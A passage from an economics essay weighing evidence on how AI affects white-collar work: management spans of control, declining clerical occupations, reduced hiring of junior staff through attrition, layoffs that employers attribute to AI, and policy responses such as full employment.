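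The new professional jobs also depended on work that computers of the time did badly, such as interpreting a market or drafting a contract. Current AI can do much of this work, so displaced clerks and new graduates can't count on growth in the same kinds of jobs to provide work for them.

### How many people one manager can supervise

Managers spend much of their time on glue work, such as collecting progress reports, passing on decisions and sorting out who does what. If AI takes over some of this, each manager can supervise more people, so a firm needs fewer managers. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), a theoretical paper by a Microsoft researcher, sets out how far this could go.

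In Farach's model, each subordinate takes up a share $c$ of a manager's time:

$$c = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1 + gK}$$

Here $c_0$ is the share without AI, $K$ is the firm's AI capability, and $g$ is how effectively that capability reduces routine coordination. The remaining term, $f$, is the time each subordinate needs for decisions that a person has to make. For example, a newsroom's AI tools can draft routine items, but an editor still decides whether to run a contested story. The manager has only one working week to divide, so the largest possible team, or span of control, is $1/c$.

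Suppose each subordinate takes an eighth of a manager's time ($c_0 = 0.125$) and AI can never reduce this below a twentieth ($f = 0.05$). The table shows how many front-line managers a firm with 1,000 other staff would need. The last column assumes that none of the work needs a person.

| AI capability, $gK$ | Share of time per subordinate | Span of control | Managers needed | Managers needed if $f = 0$ |
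|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 8 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 11.4 | 88 | 63 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 14.5 | 69 | 32 |
| 9 | 0.058 | 17.4 | 58 | 13 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 20 | 50 | Close to 0 |

The first improvement in AI removes 37 managers, and all later improvements together remove only 38 more. At a span of eight, the 125 front-line managers report to 16 higher managers, who report to two more, who report to a chief executive. Raising the span to 11.4 reduces the layers of managers from four to three, and there are still three at a span of 20.

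The firm could therefore lose 60 per cent of its front-line managers or almost all of them, depending on the value of $f$, which nobody knows. Farach calls the values in the paper "imposed, not measured". The nearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who tested how well AI models choose between ways to proceed in software and research projects. The models were right 62 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21 per cent when it emerged much later. Farach points out that this doesn't measure how much of a manager's time such decisions take. The human share could also shrink, because a firm that can cheaply try both options doesn't need a manager to choose between them in advance.

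The number of managers could also grow. Farach's model keeps $f$ fixed, but employees with AI agents may produce more work and so bring their managers more decisions. If $f$ doubled to 0.10 while AI halved the routine part, each subordinate would take 0.1375 of a manager's time. The firm would then need 138 front-line managers, 13 more than before it had AI. In a model by Xu and colleagues, which Farach cites, spans of control first narrow and later widen.

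Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also derive flatter firms from a theoretical model. This result depends largely on the assumption that any firm with a hierarchy deeper than would be best without AI can remove a layer of managers without raising its costs. Their result that middle managers are the most vulnerable depends on further assumptions about how costs and the feasibility of replacing people vary between levels.

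### Have firms become flatter?

Two studies that Farach cites suggest that companies that adopt AI become less hierarchical. Ewens and Giroud (2025) studied more than 3,100 American public companies and found that they reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI moved towards flatter structures, with a smaller proportion of middle and senior staff.

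These findings are in the direction the model predicts, but neither study shows that AI took over the managers' coordination. A firm may buy AI and, at the same time, remove a layer of management to cut costs for other reasons. A smaller proportion of managers also doesn't necessarily mean fewer managers. If a company with 20 managers among 100 staff hires 25 junior analysts, the managers' share falls from 20 to 16 per cent without anyone losing a job. And a study from 2023 provides little evidence about language models, let alone agents.

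National statistics show no collapse in management employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 20.7 million people in management occupations in 2024 and 20.9 million in 2025, or 12.8 per cent of all workers in both years. This group includes many people who are called managers but supervise few others or none, so the number of middle managers could have fallen even though the total rose.

Quartz's *Middle managers have the jobs AI still can't do* (2026) cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs that put American job advertisements for middle managers about 42 per cent lower in late 2025 than in April 2022. April 2022 was the peak, seven months before ChatGPT was released, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

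Figures from the payroll company ADP seem to show a rapid decline in support work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nela Richardson has a rare window into how AI is changing work*, reports that administrative and support roles fell from 47.5 per cent of American professional and business services in 2020 to 39.5 per cent in 2025, while technical and scientific roles grew.

The figure probably covers everyone working in "professional and business services", not just clerks. The administrative and support part of this group of industries normally includes temporary employment agencies, security firms and cleaning companies, so a fall in the share could come from fewer agency warehouse workers as easily as from fewer secretaries. Much of the period predates useful AI agents, and Richardson, ADP's chief economist, does not think AI is the main reason for the decline of white-collar work.

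### Project managers up, secretaries down

The Economist's January article tracked more than 100 large white-collar occupations in the United States from the second half of 2022 to the second half of 2025. Total employment in these occupations rose by 4 per cent. The number of project managers grew by about 30 per cent, while the number of insurance-claims clerks fell by 13 per cent and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell by 20 per cent. The Economist concluded that only routine back-office work had shrunk.

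If this is right, demand for coordinators and demand for clerks are moving in opposite directions. That would make sense if agents can do much more of an executive assistant's work than of a project manager's.

*Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives good reasons to doubt the size of these changes. The Economist reported 21 per cent more paralegals, but official annual figures show 2.6 per cent fewer. The Economist averaged monthly survey data over six months. If a different averaging period can change the result by more than 20 percentage points, the survey probably includes too few paralegals to give a reliable figure for them. Secretaries are a much larger group, so their figure should be less erratic.

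Some of the growth in project managers may also come from relabelling people who already did similar work under another title. "Project management specialist" became an official category only in 2018, and the broader category of business and financial operations grew by less than 10 per cent over the same period. In every broad category covered in the post, growth was weaker from 2022 to 2025 than from 2016 to 2019. That weakens the claim that office work is thriving, though over-hiring during the pandemic may explain some of the slowdown.

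Official figures for clerical work as a whole don't show the decline either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series for office and administrative support recorded 12.8 million employees in both 2022 and 2025, with a dip to 12.2 million in 2024. If the number of secretaries fell by a fifth, other office jobs must have grown enough to offset the loss.

The evidence from pay is mixed. *Why AI won’t wipe out white-collar jobs* (2026) reports that office and administrative workers' pay has risen by 9 per cent after inflation since late 2022. This corrects the 17 per cent given in an early version of the article, which *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* reprints. A 9 per cent rise is still large for workers whose skills are supposedly losing value. But average pay also rises when the lowest-paid clerks leave, and Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks earned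 more as their numbers fell.

### Why coordinators might multiply as clerks decline

Some of the new coordinators may be former clerks, as happened when secretaries' work became "business operations", but this could explain only part of the change. According to the LessWrong post, project management specialists were less than a tenth of the roughly ten million people in business and financial operations in 2023, so a 30 per cent rise would add fewer than 300,000 jobs. A 20 per cent fall that left 1.9 million secretaries would have removed about 470,000.

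Demand for coordinators may also rise because there are more projects to coordinate, even if the total workforce shrinks. Suppose a company runs ten projects a year, each with 900 hours of production and 100 hours of coordination. AI cuts production to 600 hours per project but doesn't help with coordination. Each project now takes 30 per cent less labour, so the company runs 13 instead of ten. Coordination rises from 1,000 to 1,300 hours, so the company needs 30 per cent more project managers. Production falls from 9,000 to 7,800 hours, and total labour falls by 9 per cent.

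Organisations that introduce AI need someone to choose the software, get the lawyers' approval and persuade departments to use it. This work may have created many coordinating jobs since 2022, but some of them will end once the AI is installed.

GitHub's developers did less project management once Copilot helped them work alone, which is evidence against a lasting boom. The Economist's data also end in 2025, before Microsoft and others sold agents that schedule meetings and request updates. Growth among coordinators up to then shows that chatbots didn't replace them, but not that agents won't.

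### Clerks with nowhere similar to go

Workers in a declining occupation can move to a similar one if it is growing. Forked Lightning describes how American telephone companies replaced operators, most of them young women, with mechanical switches between 1910 and 1940. Later generations of young women were no worse off, because they found other work, especially as typists and secretaries.

The jobs closest to a secretary's are now declining too, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections from August 2026.

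| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Median annual pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2.67 million | −5.3% | \$44,770 |
| General office clerks | 2.60 million | −6.0% | \$45,010 |
| Secretaries and assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1.89 million | −6.0% | \$47,540 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.53 million | −5.6% | \$50,670 |
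| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.95 million | −1.7% | \$38,010 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 0.16 million | −15.9% | \$58,260 |
| Data entry keyers | 0.13 million | −25.5% | \$41,340 |
| All occupations | 170.28 million | +3.5% | \$50,980 |

A 6 per cent fall over ten years is gradual, and the bureau may be underestimating how quickly agents will spread. Forked Lightning predicts that AI will eventually eliminate administrative assistants and financial clerks, though perhaps not for half a century. Either way, a secretary who becomes an office clerk or a bookkeeper moves into another shrinking occupation. Women hold about 70 per cent of American office and administrative support jobs, so most people in this position are women.

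Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI studied how easily workers could adapt if AI took their jobs. According to The Economist's summary of their research, clerical and administrative workers are the least able to adapt, because they have fewer transferable skills and less scope to move into higher-value jobs. Clerks without a degree may find it hardest, since Dillender and Forsythe found that employers asked for more skills in office support jobs as they adopted new software. A payroll clerk who became a receptionist would also earn about \$20,000 a year less, based on the median wage for each job.

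## Fewer openings rather than mass layoffs

A firm that needs fewer office workers can dismiss some of them or stop replacing those who leave. If the argument from chores is right, most firms will do the latter. Office workers would then keep their jobs but have more trouble finding new ones, and people looking for their first office job would have the most trouble.

### Shrinking without dismissals

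Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 15 per cent of them leave each year, to retire or to work somewhere else. It has to hire 150 people a year to stay the same size. If AI lets it manage with 5 per cent fewer staff, it can hire only 100 that year. The firm has then shrunk by 5 per cent without layoffs, but it has filled a third fewer openings.

More generally, if a share $a$ of the staff leaves each year and the firm's needs fall by a share $r$, its openings fall by a share $r/a$. The effect is larger where fewer people leave. Fewer people leave when other firms also cut hiring, because employees have fewer places to go. The table shows the difference if 100 people leave the firm each year instead of 150.

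| Fall in staff needed | If 150 leave | If 100 leave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 hires | 100 hires |
| 5 per cent | 100 hires | 50 hires |
| 10 per cent | 50 hires | No hires |
| 20 per cent | 50 layoffs | 100 layoffs |

Openings for newcomers to a profession can fall by far more than a third. Suppose that 100 of each firm's 150 leavers go to similar firms and 50 retire. While every firm keeps its size, people changing firms fill 100 of the 150 openings and newcomers fill the other 50. If every firm then shrinks by 50 people, only 100 openings remain, and people changing firms can fill them all, leaving none for newcomers unless more of the existing staff leave the profession.

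The vacancy-to-unemployment ratio can also fall by more than a third, because it counts the vacancies open at one moment. If the firm has 150 openings a year and takes two months to fill each, it has 25 vacancies at any time. With more applicants to choose from, it may fill a post in six weeks. If it also has only 100 openings a year, it then has only 12 or 13 vacancies at any time. If the number of people looking for this kind of work stays at 25, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. It falls further if the people the firm didn't hire keep looking.

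### Slack for juniors, tight for experts

A single ratio of vacancies to jobseekers for a whole profession can hide a large difference between experienced workers and trainees. For example, if there are 100 vacancies for 60 unemployed experienced accountants, and 40 vacancies for 120 people seeking trainee posts, the ratio is 1.7 for the experienced accountants, 0.33 for the trainees and 0.78 overall.

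Firms can't fill experts' vacancies with trainees, so the job markets for the two groups can differ for years. Somebody still has to sign off the accounts and answer for them after an experienced accountant retires, whereas an accountant whose trainee leaves may be able to give the trainee's work to an AI agent. Experts also become scarcer in Autor and Thompson's model when automation removes the easier tasks of an occupation. Trainees would normally relieve the shortage by becoming experts, but they need a first job to do so.

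### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown take these figures from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or 2 per cent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

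The size of the shortfall depends on which past trend is used for comparison. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the core white-collar industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. At that pace they would have gained about two million since April 2023, and the shortfall would be 2.7 million. But the 2010s were a long recovery from a financial crisis, whereas a trend that starts in 2005 also includes the crisis itself.

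The trend also affects how much of the decline the pandemic hiring boom can explain. If the trend rises by 400,000 jobs a year, for example, it stood at about 32 million in April 2023, when employment was 32.6 million. Losing those 600,000 extra jobs would only have returned employment to the trend, so the boom wouldn't explain why employment then fell 1.5 million below it.

The Burning Glass Institute's summary of the February article, *Axios Macro* (2026), gives three reasons for the decline: firms are correcting the over-hiring, streamlining their operations and automating more work, partly with AI. The November report adds higher interest rates. Output in these industries has continued to grow, so customers are buying more even though fewer workers produce it. The argument from chores predicts this when demand grows too slowly to absorb the hours saved, but it would also happen if firms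 had let go of people they had never needed.

The evidence on junior jobs in the November report is weaker. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. The differences are small, but the measure probably understates the decline, because the average includes the recent low years and a firm that halves its advertising at every level keeps the same entry-level share.

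Vacancy figures show a much larger fall. Quartz quotes the Kobeissi Letter, a financial commentary account on X, as saying that openings in the professional sector have dropped by 1.4 million since March 2022, to 1.0 million. That is a fall of 58 per cent. Over the same period, the monthly hiring rate fell from 6.0 to 4.2 per cent. The account also gives a "ratio of unemployed to job openings" of 4 per cent. Taken literally, that would mean 25 openings for every unemployed person, so the figure is probably the share of posts that are vacant. Quartz calls this a "tighter" market, in the everyday sense that jobs are harder to find.

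Vacancies peaked in March 2022, the month American interest rates began to rise and eight months before ChatGPT was released. So something other than language models started the decline.

National unemployment figures show little sign of trouble. The rate fell slightly to 4 per cent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Workers without degrees may even have their best job market in years. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites a Burning Glass analysis in which the unemployment gap between these workers and graduates has narrowed.

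The official statistics are poorly suited to testing the fifth premise because they classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never worked doesn't count as unemployed in any profession, so a vacancy-to-unemployment ratio for professional services leaves out the people for whom jobs should be scarcest.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records can show whether firms are hiring fewer young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records for a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and compared employment with its level in November 2022.

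Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall relative to less exposed workers of the same age is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19,$$

or 19 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent, against 6 per cent for the whole sample, so the study found no widespread job losses.

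By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. (The first version of the study emphasised a figure of 13 per cent, but this came from a different calculation.)

Young workers did not leave or lose exposed jobs more often. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at every age. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. The gap comes from hiring, as expected from the fifth premise and as happened at the Danish firms that adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two other studies that found fewer people entering junior roles, one by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger using American résumés and job advertisements, and one by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau using government employment data. But a study of unemployment claims in California found some evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed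 jobs.

Establishing that AI caused the fall in hiring is harder. A general slowdown could produce much the same pattern, because a hiring freeze most hurts people who don't yet have a job. Exposed occupations also take in more of their workers at 22 or later, since more of these occupations require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that don't need a degree and among people aged 18 to 21.

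Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. Relative employment then dropped about 17 points below its 2018–19 level, where a correction should have stopped. However, other researchers have found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, and whatever caused that may have continued.

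Interest rates look like a weaker explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers accept that rates affect total employment but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. When they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The sensitivity measure relies on pre-2020 data and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

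Remote work is another possible explanation, because firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who won't work alongside colleagues in person. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. But in the ADP data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from about 18 to 15 points. The pattern also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home. Among these, the jobs more exposed to AI include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists.

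Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation narrows the gap most, halving it to 9 points. In a larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts it from 19 to 6 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has made recent graduates harder to employ. Or perhaps AI affects graduates most because it has learned what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these possibilities, because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates.

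The sample also overrepresents large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and the survey's figure could be due to chance. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly on education, health and public administration. The fall in young people's employment in office jobs is therefore fairly well established, but how much AI contributed to it is unclear. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the August revision, presents the results as descriptive patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

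The study offers less support for the idea that automating chores is responsible. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it for help. A one-standard-deviation increase in the first kind of use was associated with about 10 per cent lower employment at ages 22 to 25. But the affected jobs include software development and customer support, where AI does the core work. Employment of young workers also grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge learned from textbooks, which chores such as expense claims don't require.

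### Routine work as training

Junior staff get much of the routine work because their time is cheap and a senior colleague can easily catch their mistakes. They also have little power to refuse it. NPower (2026), an American training charity that worked with the Burning Glass Institute, lists helpdesk tickets, data entry, software testing, basic coding and reconciliation as tasks that used to give people a start in technology. These tasks let beginners build skills and show that they were reliable. Employers now want early-career applicants to have two or three years' experience.

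Routine work also pays for training. Suppose a trainee costs a firm \$60,000 a year and takes up \$15,000 worth of senior colleagues' time. If the trainee does \$55,000 worth of routine work and \$20,000 worth of more demanding work, the firm breaks even. If an agent can do the same routine work for \$5,000, the trainee's routine work is worth only \$5,000 to the firm, which then loses \$50,000 a year on each trainee.

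The firm could treat that loss as an investment, but the trainee may leave for a competitor once trained. Every firm would then rather hire experienced people than train its own, and if they all do so, there will eventually be too few to hire. Firms could pay trainees less, ask them to stay for a fixed period or charge clients more for trainees' work. None of this is easy when clients can see that software would have done the work for less.

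How much training beginners lose to automation depends on the chore. Reconciling two sets of accounts teaches them how money moves through a company and what an error looks like. Taking minutes puts them in a room with people who make decisions. Filing a director's expense claims teaches very little after the first month, and correcting margins doesn't make anyone a better lawyer. Firms could therefore automate much of the shit work without harming beginners' training. Beginners would still need other work to justify their salaries, and some might get to the interesting tasks sooner. An AI agent can also explain its work at any hour, though a trainee who has never reconciled an account may not know when to doubt the explanation.

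### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives a total of 75,321 for November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October and the highest November figure since 2022. But employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of the year, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Their announced hiring plans for the year were 36 per cent higher.

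Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 per cent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the report. That was more than 16 times as many as in October. In November 2025 the figure was 6,280, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, and for 214,218 since Challenger began to track it separately in 2023.

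Technology companies used to make most of these announcements. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that consumer-product makers and insurers now cite AI too, and connect it to long-term plans for how they will get work done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, the most in any month on record. Much of their work consists of forms and claims, so one would expect office automation to show up early there.

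A company that announces job cuts may not need to lay anyone off. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, which is 5 to 9 per cent a year over four years. If 15 per cent of these workers left each year, as in the firm of 1,000, the company could reach its target without dismissing anyone. Most product-supply workers are also probably not office workers.

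Companies also have reason to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors may prefer to hear about automation than about weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast: a company's plan should name the work that AI changes. For example, an insurer should be able to say that an agent now sorts incoming claims, rather than refer only to "AI-driven efficiency". But some companies would rather call a cut a restructuring than admit to replacing people with software.

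Even if every attribution were correct, the 214,218 cuts since 2023 would equal only about a seventh of the 1.5 million missing jobs. The Challenger count is also a poor test of the fifth premise, because a firm that leaves posts empty usually has no cuts to announce.

### Why some counts rise and others fall

Depending on the count, American white-collar employment since 2022 has grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

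| Source | What it counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Brown | White-collar jobs | April 2023 to autumn 2026 | −2% |
| Axios | Jobs in core white-collar industries | November 2022 to early 2026 | −1.9% |
| The Economist | More than 100 white-collar occupations | Late 2022 to late 2025 | +4% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, ADP sample | November 2022 to June 2026 | +4% |
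| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Full-time office and administrative support | 2022 to 2025 | About 0 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between industries and occupations. The core white-collar industries (finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services) employ about a fifth of American workers. The 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the November report make up a similar share, so the two counts probably cover much the same people. A count by industry includes a bank's cleaners but leaves out a hospital's accountants. The number of accountants can therefore grow while banks and consultancies shrink, especially if hospitals are expanding.

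Broad occupational counts include even more people who aren't the main subject of the argument about chores. The 71.3 million managers and professionals in the official 2025 figures include nurses and teachers, so a rise in that total is weak evidence of demand for analysts and clerks.

The ADP sample contains only firms that existed throughout the period, and surviving firms tend to grow faster than average. Its 4 per cent rise is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole, though this bias matters less for comparisons within the sample.

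The start date also affects the result. April 2023 was close to the peak of white-collar employment, so a count that starts there will look worse than one that starts before the pandemic, which would include the hiring boom as well as the correction. Neither start date is wrong, but a fall from the peak can't be read as the effect of AI. The comparison with the long-run trend is fairer, although that trend might not have continued even without AI.

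### The sceptics' case

Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in his newsletter Noahpinion in September 2026 that AI is not a job-killer. The share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its record high, even though tariffs and the war with Iran should have reduced it. In a Census Bureau survey, most companies said AI had not changed their employment, and among the rest, more reported a rise than a fall. Among firms that used AI, 10 per cent said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it had introduced a task nobody had done before.

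Smith also cites research by Jonathan Hartley and others, which found that people whose jobs are more exposed to AI are more afraid of losing them, but found no link between exposure and actual job loss. His explanation is that people overestimate how much of their value to an employer lies in the tasks they can list. He also notes that in Kharazian and colleagues' study of companies that pay for AI, the heaviest spenders hired more entry-level staff as well.

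This is good evidence against mass unemployment, but much of it can't show a lack of openings. A study of job loss leaves out graduates who have never been hired. "Prime working age" normally means 25 to 54, which excludes most of the 22-to-25 age group in the ADP study. The Census survey counts companies rather than jobs, as Smith acknowledges, so ten small firms that each hire one person outweigh a large one that leaves 500 posts empty. The finding on entry-level jobs at firms that adopted AI challenges the claim of fewer openings more directly, although firms that were already growing may have been more likely to buy AI.

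Smith's strongest figures come from The Economist, which estimated in September that AI had created about a million American jobs. Employment is about 320,000 above its earlier trend in five industries involved in building data centres, and some 730,000 above trend among engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists. The Economist compares these gains with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023, and thinks the new jobs also make up for weaker hiring in back offices.

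But the estimate of these "created" jobs, like the estimate of "missing" Burning Glass jobs, compares actual employment with a trend and attributes much of the difference to AI, so anyone who doubts one for this reason should doubt the other. The new jobs also do little for the workers the argument from chores is about. A shortage of electricians doesn't help a payroll clerk who can't retrain, and the clerk is even less likely to become a mathematician.

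### How quickly demand would have to fall

Whether firms can keep shrinking by attrition depends on how fast AI reduces their need for staff. In the earlier example of a bookkeeping firm, AI saved a fifth of the hours and, with an elasticity of 0.5, the firm needed 15 per cent fewer people. A firm of 1,000 that loses 15 per cent of its staff annually normally has 150 openings a year. If AI reduces its need for staff by the same 15 per cent over ten years, it needs 1.6 per cent fewer people each year, and its openings in the first year fall to 134. If the same reduction takes three years, they fall to about 98. If it takes one year, the firm hires almost nobody.

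In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to a different kind of job over the next decade. The estimate ranges from six million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how this affects demand for labour. They think the economy could create more jobs in that time than automation replaces.

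Eleven million jobs is about 6.5 per cent of the American total, or well under 1 per cent a year. Ordinary turnover could absorb those losses if they were spread evenly, but they would fall more heavily on some occupations. Ramírez and colleagues expect office and administrative support, retail and transport to be among the groups that shrink most. Only about one in seven of the affected workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. About 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or certificate.

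Dario Amodei gave a much more alarming forecast in 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. If that took five years, the number of these jobs would fall by about 13 per cent a year. With 15 per cent of junior staff leaving annually, firms could still avoid layoffs, but they would hire only about two people a year for every 100 junior posts, instead of 15. The forecast goes well beyond the argument from chores, because it assumes that AI can do most of what junior employees do, including their core work.

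### Full employment as a goal

Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents, wants governments to maintain full employment, so that nearly everyone who wants a job can find one. Irwin and Brown report that he prefers this to relying on cash payments for people who lose their jobs to AI. Governments would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas with unmet needs, such as caregiving, education and public services. When jobs are plentiful, workers are more likely to have several offers and can ask for better pay and conditions.

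Attrition somewhat strengthens Sperling's case, because unemployment insurance and redundancy pay go to people who have had a job and do little for a graduate whom nobody has hired. A cash payment could replace the graduate's income but not the experience that later employers will ask for. Firms also have more reason to train beginners when they can't find experienced staff.

New government-funded care jobs wouldn't necessarily make employers compete harder for office workers. A 50-year-old secretary may not want to become a carer, or be able to afford the training, and a year in a care home gives a trainee accountant little of the experience that accounting firms want. The jobs would have to pay enough to attract such people, which would make the programme more expensive. Its funding also depends on the government being able to tax the gains from AI, which may go to companies and shareholders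 who are good at avoiding tax. A government could instead subsidise junior posts in the professions. That would keep the route into office work open, but it would also pay firms for some trainees they would have hired anyway.
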